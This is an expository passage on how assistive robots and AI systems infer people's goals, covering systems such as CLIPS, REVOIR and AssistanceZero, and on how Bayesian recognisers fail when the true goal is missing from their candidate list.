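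### Combining actions with instructions

Suppose Alice puts three plates on the table and asks a robot, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The robot can infer what to fetch from her words and how many from the plates. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* presents CLIPS, a system that uses both kinds of evidence.

CLIPS assumes that the person uses the Boltzmann rule to make a joint plan for themselves and the assistant, and sometimes mentions a few of its steps aloud. For each candidate goal, a planner works out the joint plan, and a language model estimates how likely the person would be to describe its steps in those words. CLIPS then multiplies the goal's prior by the probabilities of the actions and the words. It chooses its action by expected cost, as Javdani and colleagues do.

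Both systems exclude the assistant's own actions from the evidence. If CLIPS treated its own inaction as part of the person's plan, it could infer that the person has a goal that needs no help. If the robot arm counted its own movements as evidence, moving the fork towards a bite would make it more confident in its own guess that the person wanted that bite.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and on 25 household problems with between 6 and 12 possible tasks. The table shows the average probability that each method gave to the true goal:

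| Evidence used | Puzzles | Household problems |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

People who judged the puzzles gave the true gem an average probability of 0.67. Assistants that used only one kind of evidence took 26 to 68 per cent more steps than CLIPS to reach the goal.

In one puzzle, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem because it is useful for either goal. The robot put out both the milk and the cream cheese for the same reason.

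CLIPS calculates a probability for every goal on its list, so in its tested form it would not work with billions of goals. It also cannot ask which door the person means. Its rule for choosing actions, like the robot arm's, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so asking a question never has any value.

### When a question is worth its cost

In the breakfast example, knowing what Alice wants would let the robot save her 40 seconds whatever her choice, instead of 15. Asking her is therefore worthwhile if the question delays her by less than 25 seconds. If the probability of cereal were 0.9, pouring it without asking would save 33 seconds on average, so knowing the answer would save only 7 more. The robot might then ask while she is waiting for the kettle, but not while she is on the phone.

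Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a system called REVOIR. It estimates the value of acting now, V_act, and the value of asking first:

V_ask = E[V_act after the answer] − cost of the question − cost of the answer.

REVOIR asks a question only if V_ask is greater than V_act. To estimate these values, a language model proposes several interpretations of the request, gives each a weight, and simulates how a person who meant each one would answer. REVOIR then works out how well it could act after each answer.

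Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that free information never makes the best available action worse on average, because the robot can always ignore an answer and do what it would have done anyway. They assume that the robot correctly predicts how likely each answer is and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. REVOIR's weights are scores from a language model, so nothing guarantees that they meet this condition.

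An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have little value. If Alice is equally likely to want tea or coffee, asking her which she wants would remove all the uncertainty. But if the robot can only boil the kettle, her answer has no value, because the robot will boil the kettle either way. GOOD, the dialogue system that ranks goals by win rate, does not make this distinction because it uses a fixed threshold to decide when to act.

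REVOIR and a version of it that tried to reduce uncertainty both used a small language model to answer ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR's answers scored 0.55 out of 1 after it asked an average of 5.6 questions, while the other version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The answers were about equally good, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions.

In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR had to cook while respecting hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. When it had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the hidden preferences. A model trained to decide when to ask satisfied 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked scored about six percentage points lower than REVOIR.

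The right number of questions also depends on how easily the person can fix a mistake. When users could correct answers afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections fell, whereas it rose for the other methods compared. Ordinary language-model assistants also generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, but they did so whether or not a question would have helped.

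All these tests used simulated users. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the value of a question that helps only in combination with a second one. In the kitchen, it asked everything before it started cooking, so it could also miss the value of waiting a few seconds to see which cupboard Alice opens.

### Turning a game into a decision problem

An assistant that could plan over the whole interaction would weigh acting, asking and waiting against one another. An assistance game describes this problem, but it is hard to solve because each player's best action depends on what the other does. For example, the person might choose their first action to give the assistant a clue, the assistant should interpret the action with that in mind, and the person might take that interpretation into account when choosing.

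Researchers usually avoid this regress by fixing a model of the person, a policy π_H(aᴴ | s, θ) that gives the probability of each action aᴴ in state s if the person has goal θ. The person then becomes part of the assistant's environment. Her goal is a hidden part of the state, and her actions are observations that give evidence about it. Because the assistant is the only player left, the game becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of decisions in which some of the state is hidden.

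After each of the person's actions, the assistant updates its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule, using the person's policy to compute the likelihood. Unlike ordinary goal recognition, a solution to the POMDP specifies what the assistant should do for every possible belief, and it accounts for what the assistant will learn later. Asking a question or waiting for another clue is therefore valuable if it leads to better actions.

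Exact solutions are intractable in general, so the robot arm, CLIPS and REVOIR all use shortcuts. A solution is also guaranteed to be best for a person only if the model describes that person accurately.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated games in which both the person and the assistant learn, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Over many rounds, their algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward from the best joint strategy. They prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but this is little help if every combination of household facts counts as a separate state.

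### How AssistanceZero works

Laidlaw and colleagues train assistants in their Minecraft game using a fixed model of the person. The person can see a plan of the house, but the assistant can't. Placing or breaking a block earns one point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses one point if it takes it further away.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that improves a policy by trial and error. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. They think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the house and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward.

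AssistanceZero separates these two tasks. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero reads the history of the game and has four outputs, called heads:

- The policy head suggests which actions the assistant should consider.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
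- The goal head gives the probability of each of the ten block types at each location in the finished house.
- The human action head predicts what the person will do next.

To choose an action, the program runs many short simulations from the current position. In each one, it picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a response from the human action head and estimates the reward using the goal head. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation the search has not yet covered, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The results form a tree of possible futures, and the search returns most often to the branches that look best.

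The search also adds each simulated response by the person to the network's input history, so the predicted house can change during the search. This lets the search account for what the assistant might learn from the person's next action.

The policy head learns to imitate the results of the search, and the value head learns to predict the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the true house and the person's actual actions, which are both known after a training game.

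The goal head lets the assistant help before it knows the whole design. If a block has probability p of being correct, placing it has an expected immediate reward of

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1.

This value is 0.8 when a block is 90 per cent likely to be right and zero when it is 50 per cent likely. The assistant can therefore dig out the foundation once the person has outlined it, and leave the decorations until later.

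### Tests with simulated and real people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with PPO using one model of the person, then with an imitation-trained assistant using a more realistic model. They counted how many blocks the simulated person had to place or break:

| Test | Assistant | Person's actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | None | 200 | – |
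| First model | Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| First model | AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
| Second model | None | 245 | – |
| Second model | Imitation-trained | 241 | 3% |
| Second model | AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero did just as well in the first test when it used only the policy head, without searching. The search therefore helped mainly in training the network, and the trained assistant can respond without it.

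The choice of human model strongly affected how well the assistants worked. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and compared several models with them. Reward-maximising models, including one close to Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions badly and produced the least effective assistants. A model that only imitated the recordings made better predictions but built too slowly. The second model in the table, which combined imitation with search, had built 91 per cent of the house after 20 minutes, compared with 95 per cent for people.

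Sixteen people built a house alone and with three different assistants, without knowing which was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human player. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed others like them.

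One weakness of the comparison with imitation is that the imitation-trained assistant had only nine recorded games from which to learn how an expert helps, although it had first learned to predict builders' actions from 10,000 simulated games. With more recordings, it might have done much better. The human study still shows that an assistant trained with a simulated person can help real people, at least with this kind of task.

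### What the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ shows

The figure counts possible arrangements of blocks, almost all of which would look like random clutter. The training and test houses all came from one dataset, which earlier researchers had collected by asking people to build any house they liked. AssistanceZero had not seen the test houses before, so it had to generalise, but it could rely on features houses share, such as walls, floors and roofs. The results don't show whether it could help someone build a boat or a maze. A similar test in Alice's kitchen would show that a robot can recognise a new combination of breakfast dishes, but not that it can recognise flower arranging.

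AssistanceZero's goal head produces a probability for each of ten block types at each of the grid's 1,100 locations. That is 11,000 probabilities, rather than one for each of the 10⁴⁰⁰ designs. This makes the method practical because the output grows in proportion to the number of locations, while the number of designs grows exponentially.

A belief divided into separate parts like this is called a *factored belief*, and it leaves out how the parts depend on one another. Suppose the assistant knows that a wall's 20 blocks will be either all oak or all stone, with equal probability. The goal head can express only that each block has a 0.5 probability of being oak and a 0.5 probability of being stone. If the assistant sampled each block independently, nearly every sample would wrongly mix the two materials, since the chance of a wall made of only one is 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about one in 524,000.

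Losing the dependence between blocks does limited harm in this Minecraft game because the reward is a sum over individual blocks, so the expected reward of placing them depends only on their separate probabilities. The network can also learn the dependence through how its predictions change, even though no single set of predictions expresses it. For example, when the person places one oak block, the network can use the new history to raise the probability of oak everywhere in the wall.

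The loss would matter more if the reward depended on the whole design. Suppose the person gives 20 points to a wall that matches the plan exactly and none to any other. An oak wall has an even chance of being right, so its expected reward is 10 points. An assistant that multiplied the 20 separate probabilities would estimate the reward at about 0.00002 points and have no reason to build it. For the same reason, the goal head does not give a reliable probability for a complete house, even if its probability for each block is perfectly calibrated.

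Some parts of household goals depend on each other and some don't. Factored beliefs improved REVOIR's results in the simulated kitchen, probably because preferences about milk have little to do with preferences about when to serve drinks. But if Alice is equally likely to want a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk, separate beliefs about the food and the topping would give a probability of 0.25 to cereal with cream cheese. A designer could treat each dish and its topping as a single part, but would have to know which parts belong together.

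### When the person acts to be understood

A fixed model of the person usually assumes keyhole recognition, but in intended recognition the person chooses actions partly to inform the assistant. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) analyse when this lets the assistant identify the goal after a single action.

In one example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks already form a short tower, and the person wants to build one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the next block, and the robot places the last one.

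A literal robot assumes that the person is thinking only about the building. Someone who wants A must place a block at the side, while someone who wants B could start with either position and does each half the time. If the prior probability of A is b and the robot sees a block at the side, its posterior is

P(A | side) = b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If the prior for A is 0.2, the posterior is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. The person can't prevent this by starting on top, because that position is wrong for A and would make the robot assign B a probability of 1. Whenever the prior for A is below one third, someone who wants A has no action that leads to A. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the formula already describes a perfectly rational builder.

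A *pragmatic* robot expects the person to think about how the robot will interpret each action. Someone who wants B can make this clear by placing the first block on top, which takes no extra work because B needs a block there anyway. If the person places the first block at the side instead, the robot therefore gives A a posterior of 1.

This works well only if the person does signal. With a prior of 0.2 for A, the robot completes the right shape this often:

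| Robot | Person signals | Person thinks only about building |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 100% | 60% |

The pragmatic robot does worse in the last column because half of the people who want B start at the side, and the robot infers that they want A. In this example, pragmatic interpretation is better on average only if more than half of people signal. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge the criticism that such methods are sensitive to the model of the person, but respond that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even when the model is wrong, because the robot reacts more strongly to what people do. Someone who wants A can always get it from the pragmatic robot but never from the literal one.

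Their guarantee also requires the person and the robot to know the same prior, and it applies in the limit where both are perfectly rational. Each goal must have best signals that no other goal shares, and using those signals must not make the task harder.

The running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but the requirement that each goal have its own signal is much more limiting, because there can't be more goals than actions available to the person. The Minecraft game has just over 20,000 possible actions, many of them unavailable at any given moment, so one action could never single out one of 10⁴⁰⁰ designs. People could still signal one part of a goal at a time, as Alice might by holding up a mug. Such signals would only narrow down the possibilities, and Lazarski and Fisac leave them to future work.

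## What happens when the true goal is not among the candidates

Watching a person, asking questions and interpreting signals all narrow down a set of possible goals, but they can't identify the person's goal if it isn't in the set. When Alice takes down a mug to hold some flowers, a robot whose candidate goals are all breakfasts can only work out which breakfast best fits her action.

The failure occurs when the recogniser gives the true goal a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior stays at zero whatever Alice does next. A goal with a prior of one in a billion is still a candidate, although it can be almost as hard to recognise as a missing one.

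### Four ways to miss a goal

Sometimes the recogniser can represent the goal but never evaluates it, as often happened with the word *chump* in the game with lettered blocks. More samples or better proposals would fix this.

In other cases the recogniser has no way to represent the goal. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that learns from being pushed. A woman pushes it away because it is too close to her. Its model includes the distance to the table but not the distance to people, and the push happens to move the arm down a little, so it learns to stay closer to the table. The researchers also recorded 12 people pushing an arm carrying a cup, and calculated what it would have learned with features removed from its model. Pushes meant to correct a missing feature noticeably changed the remaining ones, so ordinary learning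 would have taught the robot things that nobody intended.

The person may also have several goals, or none, when the recogniser allows for exactly one. Suppose Alice wants both coffee and cereal, and each action towards one is four times as likely under that goal as under the other. After five coffee actions, the odds are 1,024 to 1 for coffee. After three cereal actions, they are still 16 to 1, so the recogniser assigns a 94 per cent probability to her wanting only coffee. If she is just wandering around the kitchen while talking on the phone, the recogniser will still divide all its probability among breakfast goals.

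Finally, the recogniser can have the right goal on its list but be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. If Alice takes the tinned coffee because she hasn't noticed the beans, a robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she prefers the tin. It can be as confident in this wrong answer as it would be if her true goal were missing from the list.

### Why a wrong goal can look certain

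Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. Suppose the robot considers three goals with equal priors, all of them wrong:

| Goal | Likelihood of Alice's actions | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10⁻⁸ | 0.989 |
| Cereal | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.010 |
| Juice | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 |

Coffee explains her actions badly, but 100 times better than cereal does, so it gets nearly all the probability. Likelihoods of 0.5, 0.005 and 0.0005 would give the same posteriors, because the rule divides each score by the total, which cancels any common factor. For the same reason, a recogniser with a single candidate would always give it a probability of 1. The total shows how well the candidates fit as a group, but most recognisers use it only for rescaling.

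A small likelihood doesn't prove that the true goal is missing from the candidates. If Alice chooses among ten equally likely options at each step, any sequence of eight actions has a probability of 10⁻⁸, even when her goal is on the list. To interpret the likelihood, the robot would have to know how large it should be if the candidate goal were correct.

*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an example in which the data strongly favor a terrible hypothesis over a worse one. In a kitchen version, one hypothesis is that Alice makes coffee on exactly 10 per cent of mornings, and the other is that the share is below 10 per cent, with every value equally likely. She then makes coffee 99 mornings in a row. This favors the first hypothesis by 100 to 1, so its posterior is 0.99 if the priors were equal. Yet under that hypothesis, the probability of those 99 mornings was only 10⁻⁹⁹.

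### How more evidence can make things worse

One might expect the robot's mistake to correct itself as Alice does more. Whether it does depends on how closely each candidate matches her behaviour, which statisticians measure with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)).

P(x) is the real probability of observation x, Q(x) is its probability under a candidate goal, and the sum runs over all possible observations. The divergence is zero if P and Q match exactly and grows as they differ more.

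Suppose the robot records only where in the kitchen each action takes place. Alice is arranging flowers, and the robot's candidates are coffee and cereal:

| Place | Alice's real behaviour | Predicted for coffee | Predicted for cereal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Cupboard | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Refrigerator | 10% | 20% | 40% |

The divergence is about 0.09 for coffee and 0.43 for cereal, so coffee is the closer wrong goal. Each action at the sink doubles the odds of coffee over cereal, each one at the refrigerator halves them, and actions at the cupboard leave them unchanged. Ten typical actions include six at the sink and one at the refrigerator. With equal priors, that makes the odds 32 to 1 and the posterior for coffee 0.97. After 20 typical actions, the posterior is 0.999.

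The evidence against coffee has also grown. Someone arranging flowers is almost six times as likely to take those 20 actions as someone making coffee. The robot can't use this evidence, because its only other candidate is cereal, which fits even worse.

Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that the posterior eventually concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth under certain conditions, including independent observations from a single unchanging source. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for much larger classes of model.

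A person's actions depend on one another; for example, brewing usually follows grinding. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) extends the result to dependent observations. The main condition is that each candidate's average fit per observation converges in the long run. A candidate's probability then falls exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence minus the smallest divergence among the candidates. In the kitchen example this difference is about 0.35, so the odds against cereal grow by a factor of about 1.4 per action.

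With a short list of goals, the posterior concentrates on the closest hypothesis as long as every goal has a prior above zero. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples with infinite sets of hypotheses in which putting some prior probability near the closest one is not enough. An assistant's actions also affect what it observes, and *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the closest hypothesis then depends on how often the learner has taken each action. If the robot keeps fetching things for Alice, its help can therefore change which wrong goal it attributes to her.

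These theorems describe long-run behaviour, so they apply more directly to a robot that learns about Alice's values over months than to a single breakfast. Still, the kitchen example took only ten actions to reach 97 per cent.

#### When two wrong goals fit equally well

When two wrong goals are equally close to the true one, Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that the posterior will stay near 50–50, though that would be sensible. Berk showed that the posterior can keep shifting among several candidates forever instead of settling on a fixed division between them.

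Suppose Alice wanders about while on the phone, with 40 per cent of her actions at the sink, 40 per cent at the refrigerator and 20 per cent at the cupboard. Coffee and cereal explain her actions equally badly. The odds between them double and halve at random, and the gap between the numbers of doublings and halvings tends to grow as she takes more actions. After 100 actions, there is about a 54 per cent chance that the robot assigns more than 98 per cent probability to one of the two, and which one is a matter of luck.

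Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found real cases of such instability. An influential comparison of nine models of the economy had given one of them a posterior of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the original data to make 1,000 new datasets and repeated the comparison on each. In 35 per cent of the datasets, some model had a posterior above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five. In a study of how brain regions process speech, the published posterior for one hypothesis was 1.00, but resampling sometimes produced equally conclusive support for a rival.

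They then worked out mathematically what causes this overconfidence in linear regression, a standard method for fitting straight-line relationships. It is likely when the candidates approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the others are not, and when they underestimate how variable the data are. A handful of widely separated candidates is especially risky, and a list of four breakfasts fits that description. A robot that sets β too high also underestimates how variable people are. The mathematics doesn't cover goal recognition directly, so this comparison is only an analogy.

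### Removing the true goal on purpose

Direct tests of this failure are rare because the usual benchmarks always include the true goal. Anschel and Keren (2026) ran one with WoRD, a recogniser that infers where a moving agent is heading. WoRD uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples step by step. For each candidate destination, it generates paths that lead there and adjusts them to match the agent's observed positions. It then uses the remaining mismatch as a likelihood and applies Bayes' rule.

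The test took place in a simulated square world, ten metres on each side, with two goals and one round obstacle between them and the start. In each of 200 episodes, the researchers removed the agent's real destination from the list. The recognisers had to choose among the other goal and two places well off the agent's path. These were the results at the last step:

| Recogniser | Average confidence in its top choice | Episodes with confidence of at least 0.9 | Entropy |
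|---|---|---|---|
| WoRD | 0.80 | 3% | 0.58 |
| Particle filter | 0.82 | 38% | 0.45 |
| Distance and direction only | 0.98 | 95% | 0.04 |
| Kalman filter (OWR) | 1.00 | 100% | 0.00 |

The Kalman filter tracks the agent with a separate hand-written motion model for each destination, and the particle filter keeps many weighted guesses about the agent's position and destination. Entropy measures how widely a recogniser spreads its probability, and it is 1.10 for three equally likely candidates.

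The Kalman filter's result is a practical example of what the table of tiny likelihoods shows. The filter assigns almost no likelihood to even small departures from its predicted paths, so whichever wrong destination fits slightly better gets nearly all the probability. WoRD penalizes departures less, so the other destinations keep some probability.

When no candidate fits, WoRD's average confidence is still 0.80, which is far above one third and only slightly below the particle filter's. Anschel and Keren are therefore too generous when they write that WoRD gives no candidate confident probability in this case. Its advantage is mostly that it rarely goes above 0.9. In the breakfast example where the wrong dish wasted 30 seconds, the robot should pour the cereal once the probability of cereal passes 0.64. Because WoRD averaged 0.80 while reaching 0.9 in only 3 per cent of episodes, its confidence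 must have been at least 0.64 in more than half of them, and a robot using that threshold would usually have acted on a wrong goal.

The small test world limits how far these results generalise. Two of the three wrong candidates were obviously implausible, and the researchers did not repeat the removal test with their recordings of real pedestrians and vehicles. In those recordings, the true destination was always on the list, yet WoRD still gave a wrong one a probability of at least 0.92 at 17 per cent of moments for pedestrians, compared with 51 per cent for a standard neural network classifier. The researchers could not include this classifier in the removal test because its list of possible answers is fixed during training.

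A neuroscience test had a similar result. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compared several models of how brain cells connect, after leaving out the one that had generated the data. The posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models, usually ones similar to the missing model. The models with zero probability were almost all very different from it.

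A wrong posterior can therefore still help rule out goals. If the person wants a latte, which is not among the candidates, and the closest candidate is black coffee, the robot's help will be mostly right. But the divergence measures similarity in behaviour, which may not match similarity in the help the person wants. Filling a mug with flowers and filling it with coffee both start at the same cupboard, but a robot that infers coffee might pour hot water over the flowers.

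### Errors about what the person could have done

Every likelihood depends on what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot has the wrong list of alternatives. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, larger pack. The robot assumes she saw both and infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

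If the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list of options, the robot at least knows that its list is wrong. The harder cases are those where her choice is on the list but some of the alternatives are wrong. The researchers simulated these on four maps with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route among those available to them, and the robot inferred how much they disliked lava and how much they cared about a short trip. *Regret* is the reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options:

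| Robot's list of options | Who could choose the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some out | The person | 0.04 |
| Includes extra ones | The person | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and includes extra ones | The person | 0.00 |
| Includes extra ones | Nobody, but the robot thinks the person could | 0.23 |
| Leaves some out and includes extra ones | Nobody, but the robot thinks the person could | 2.06 |

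The robot does worst when the person's choice is the one she likes least among the options it thinks she had. Suppose Alice has only tinned and instant coffee. She dislikes both, but she dislikes instant more, so she takes the tinned. The robot thinks she was choosing among fresh beans, tea and tinned coffee, so it concludes that she likes tinned coffee best, when she likes it least of the three. If its list had also included instant coffee, the robot would at least have learned correctly that she prefers tinned to instant. On the lava maps, the robot could conclude that a person whose few available routes were all bad wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible.

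Such reversals are rare but serious. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the robot usually behaved as well as it would have with the right list. In the worst group, one of the 24 tests had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of that group's average.

Some of the errors in the table cancel out, which is also surprising. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each list is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. Any harm from mistaking list A for list B is offset by an equal benefit from mistaking B for A. But this is an average over many situations, so a person can still be harmed in a particular one.

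They also tested a more human mistake. The person took "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, so they considered only routes that ended there, all of which crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava but never reached the goal. Its regret was 0.67 even though its beliefs were less confident than they should have been, so low confidence alone does not guarantee good help.

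The researchers suggest that robots should assume people have many options, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. But this assumption can also cause errors, as in the peanut mistake, where the robot assumed one option too many. The experiments used randomly generated lists and simulated people who always chose their best available option, so they don't show how often real shoppers or cooks would cause each kind of error. The person's true reward function was always among those the robot considered, so errors can occur even when the set of goals is complete.

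### Whether a larger goal space solves the problem

The obvious response to missing goals is to add more. The best evidence for doing so comes from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). In the paper, a simulated person gives a robot orders, some of which are mistaken. The robot tries to infer the person's preferences, which are a weighted sum of features, and then decides whether to follow each order.

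When the robot's model included irrelevant features, it still learned the right preferences eventually and did better than a robot that obeyed every order. When its model lacked features that mattered, it could do worse than the obedient robot, because it overruled orders it should have followed. Milli and colleagues conclude that including too many features is far better than including too few.

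With enough evidence, a model can reduce an extra feature's weight to zero, but no evidence can make it give weight to a feature it doesn't include. The same holds for goals. If "put flowers in a mug" has even a small prior, seeing Alice put the stems in a mug can immediately make it the leading explanation.

However, the extra features in these simulations were harmless partly because the model of the person's behaviour was right, apart from how reliably they gave good orders. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show how a wrong model can make extra complexity harmful. They fitted regression models that assumed constant noise to data in which the noise varied. As the amount of data increased, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models. In goal recognition, a larger space similarly gives the recogniser more ways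 to compensate for errors in its behaviour model, as when the hierarchical planner accounted for some stray milk by adding a vanilla pudding to the carbonara.

A larger goal space also contains more wrong goals that happen to fit what Alice does. Suppose each of her actions rules out half of the remaining wrong goals. The robot then needs about five actions to find the right goal among 20 candidates. It needs about 32 for the 3.5 billion goals built from 20 household facts, and Alice may have finished breakfast by then. For the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible Minecraft buildings, it needs about 1,330.

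Anschel and Keren measured a small version of this effect. They kept both real goals in their toy world and added destinations away from the agent's routes:

| Candidates | Accuracy | Average confidence in top choice | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 real goals | 93% | 0.91 | 0% |
| 2 real goals and 2 irrelevant ones | 82% | 0.63 | 24% |
| 2 real goals and 6 irrelevant ones | 75% | 0.60 | 30% |

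The paper emphasises that WoRD's confidence fell along with its accuracy, which is what an assistant needs. The last column, which shows how often WoRD gave a wrong destination a probability of at least 0.92, is less reassuring, because six irrelevant candidates raised this share from zero to 30 per cent. The paper doesn't explain how the share can exceed the 25 per cent of answers that were wrong, but the two columns presumably cover different moments in each episode. The filters with hand-written motion models stayed fully confident in this test because they ruled out the irrelevant places completely. Ruling out places this strictly protects them against extra candidates, but it also makes them certain of a wrong goal when the right one is missing.

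Competing candidate goals do less harm when they call for the same help, as with the many Minecraft houses that all needed a foundation. But adding more household facts would only give the robot billions more breakfasts and chores to consider as goals, and it still couldn't represent a person's wish to be left alone in the kitchen.

A designer who adds unusual goals also has to give them small priors, or the robot would infer flower arranging whenever Alice took a mug. Suppose making coffee has a prior of 0.3 and arranging flowers has a prior of one in a million. If each of her actions is twice as likely under flower arranging as under coffee making, the robot needs 19 actions before flower arranging becomes the more probable of the two. A recogniser that evaluates only 20 proposed goals may never evaluate flower arranging. In practice, a goal with a tiny prior is missing for most of the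 time when help would be useful.

A larger goal space is still better than a smaller one when the added goals are things people want and the behaviour model is reasonably good. The larger space reduces how often the robot encounters a goal it can't represent, but as Bobu and colleagues point out, any model will fail to capture the motives behind some human actions.

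## How an assistant can notice a missing goal and what it can do

Since no list of goals is complete, an assistant has to notice when a person wants something that isn't on its list. This is easy when the person makes a choice that the assistant's model treats as impossible, because the model must then be wrong. In that case, Freedman and colleagues recommend that the assistant fall back on a safe default behaviour. But most recognisers give every available action at least a small probability, so nothing the person does will look impossible. The assistant then has to decide how improbable the person's actions must become before it stops relying on any of its candidate goals.

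### Adding "none of these" to the list

One remedy is to add a candidate called "none of these" and update its probability by Bayes' rule along with those of the named goals. Like them, it needs a prior and a likelihood. The simplest assumption for the likelihood is that someone with an unlisted goal chooses actions at random.

In the earlier example, Alice's actions had likelihoods of 10⁻⁸ for coffee, 10⁻¹⁰ for cereal and 10⁻¹¹ for juice, which gave coffee a posterior of 0.989. Suppose she took ten steps and had four possible actions at each. Random behaviour then has a likelihood of (1/4)¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, almost 100 times the likelihood for coffee. If "none of these" has a prior of 0.05 and the other three share the remaining 0.95 equally, its posterior is

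(0.05 × 9.5 × 10⁻⁷) / (0.05 × 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.317 × 1.011 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.94.

Coffee falls to 0.06, so the robot no longer has a good reason to start brewing. The exact prior matters fairly little, since a prior of 0.01 would still give "none of these" a posterior of 0.74. The number of actions that the designer counts as possible matters much more:

| Possible actions per step | Likelihood of random behaviour | Posterior of "none of these" |
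|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 94% |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 62% |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 21% |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.2% |

The table keeps the likelihoods of the three named goals fixed. This is reasonable if someone making breakfast would almost never take the extra actions, such as stacking the chairs. Adding such actions makes any particular sequence much less probable for someone acting at random. With ten actions per step, the robot is again about 99 per cent sure of coffee, although neither Alice's behaviour nor the breakfast models have changed.

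A person with an unlisted goal also doesn't act at random. When Alice arranges flowers, the earlier robot, which records only where each action takes place, sees her go to the sink six times, the cupboard three times and the refrigerator once in ten typical actions. The likelihood of that sequence is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ for coffee but only 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for random movement among the three places. With coffee and cereal as the named candidates, the probability of "none of these" falls from its prior of 5 per cent to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent after 20 typical actions, because arranging flowers looks more like making coffee than like moving at random.

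A more flexible model could learn Alice's pattern from her actions. It might predict each place with probability (n + 1) / (N + 3), where n is the number of times she has gone there and N is her total number of actions so far. This model eventually becomes more probable than the coffee goal because it can match any pattern, but it starts by treating every place as equally likely. Its posterior is only 12 per cent after 40 typical actions and reaches 92 per cent after 100, when the flowers would be long finished.

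A "none of these" option therefore works best when the person's behaviour fits every candidate goal very badly. It is still better than having no such option. Anschel and Keren's WoRD has none and assumes that the agent is heading for one of the listed destinations.

### Measuring how well any goal fits

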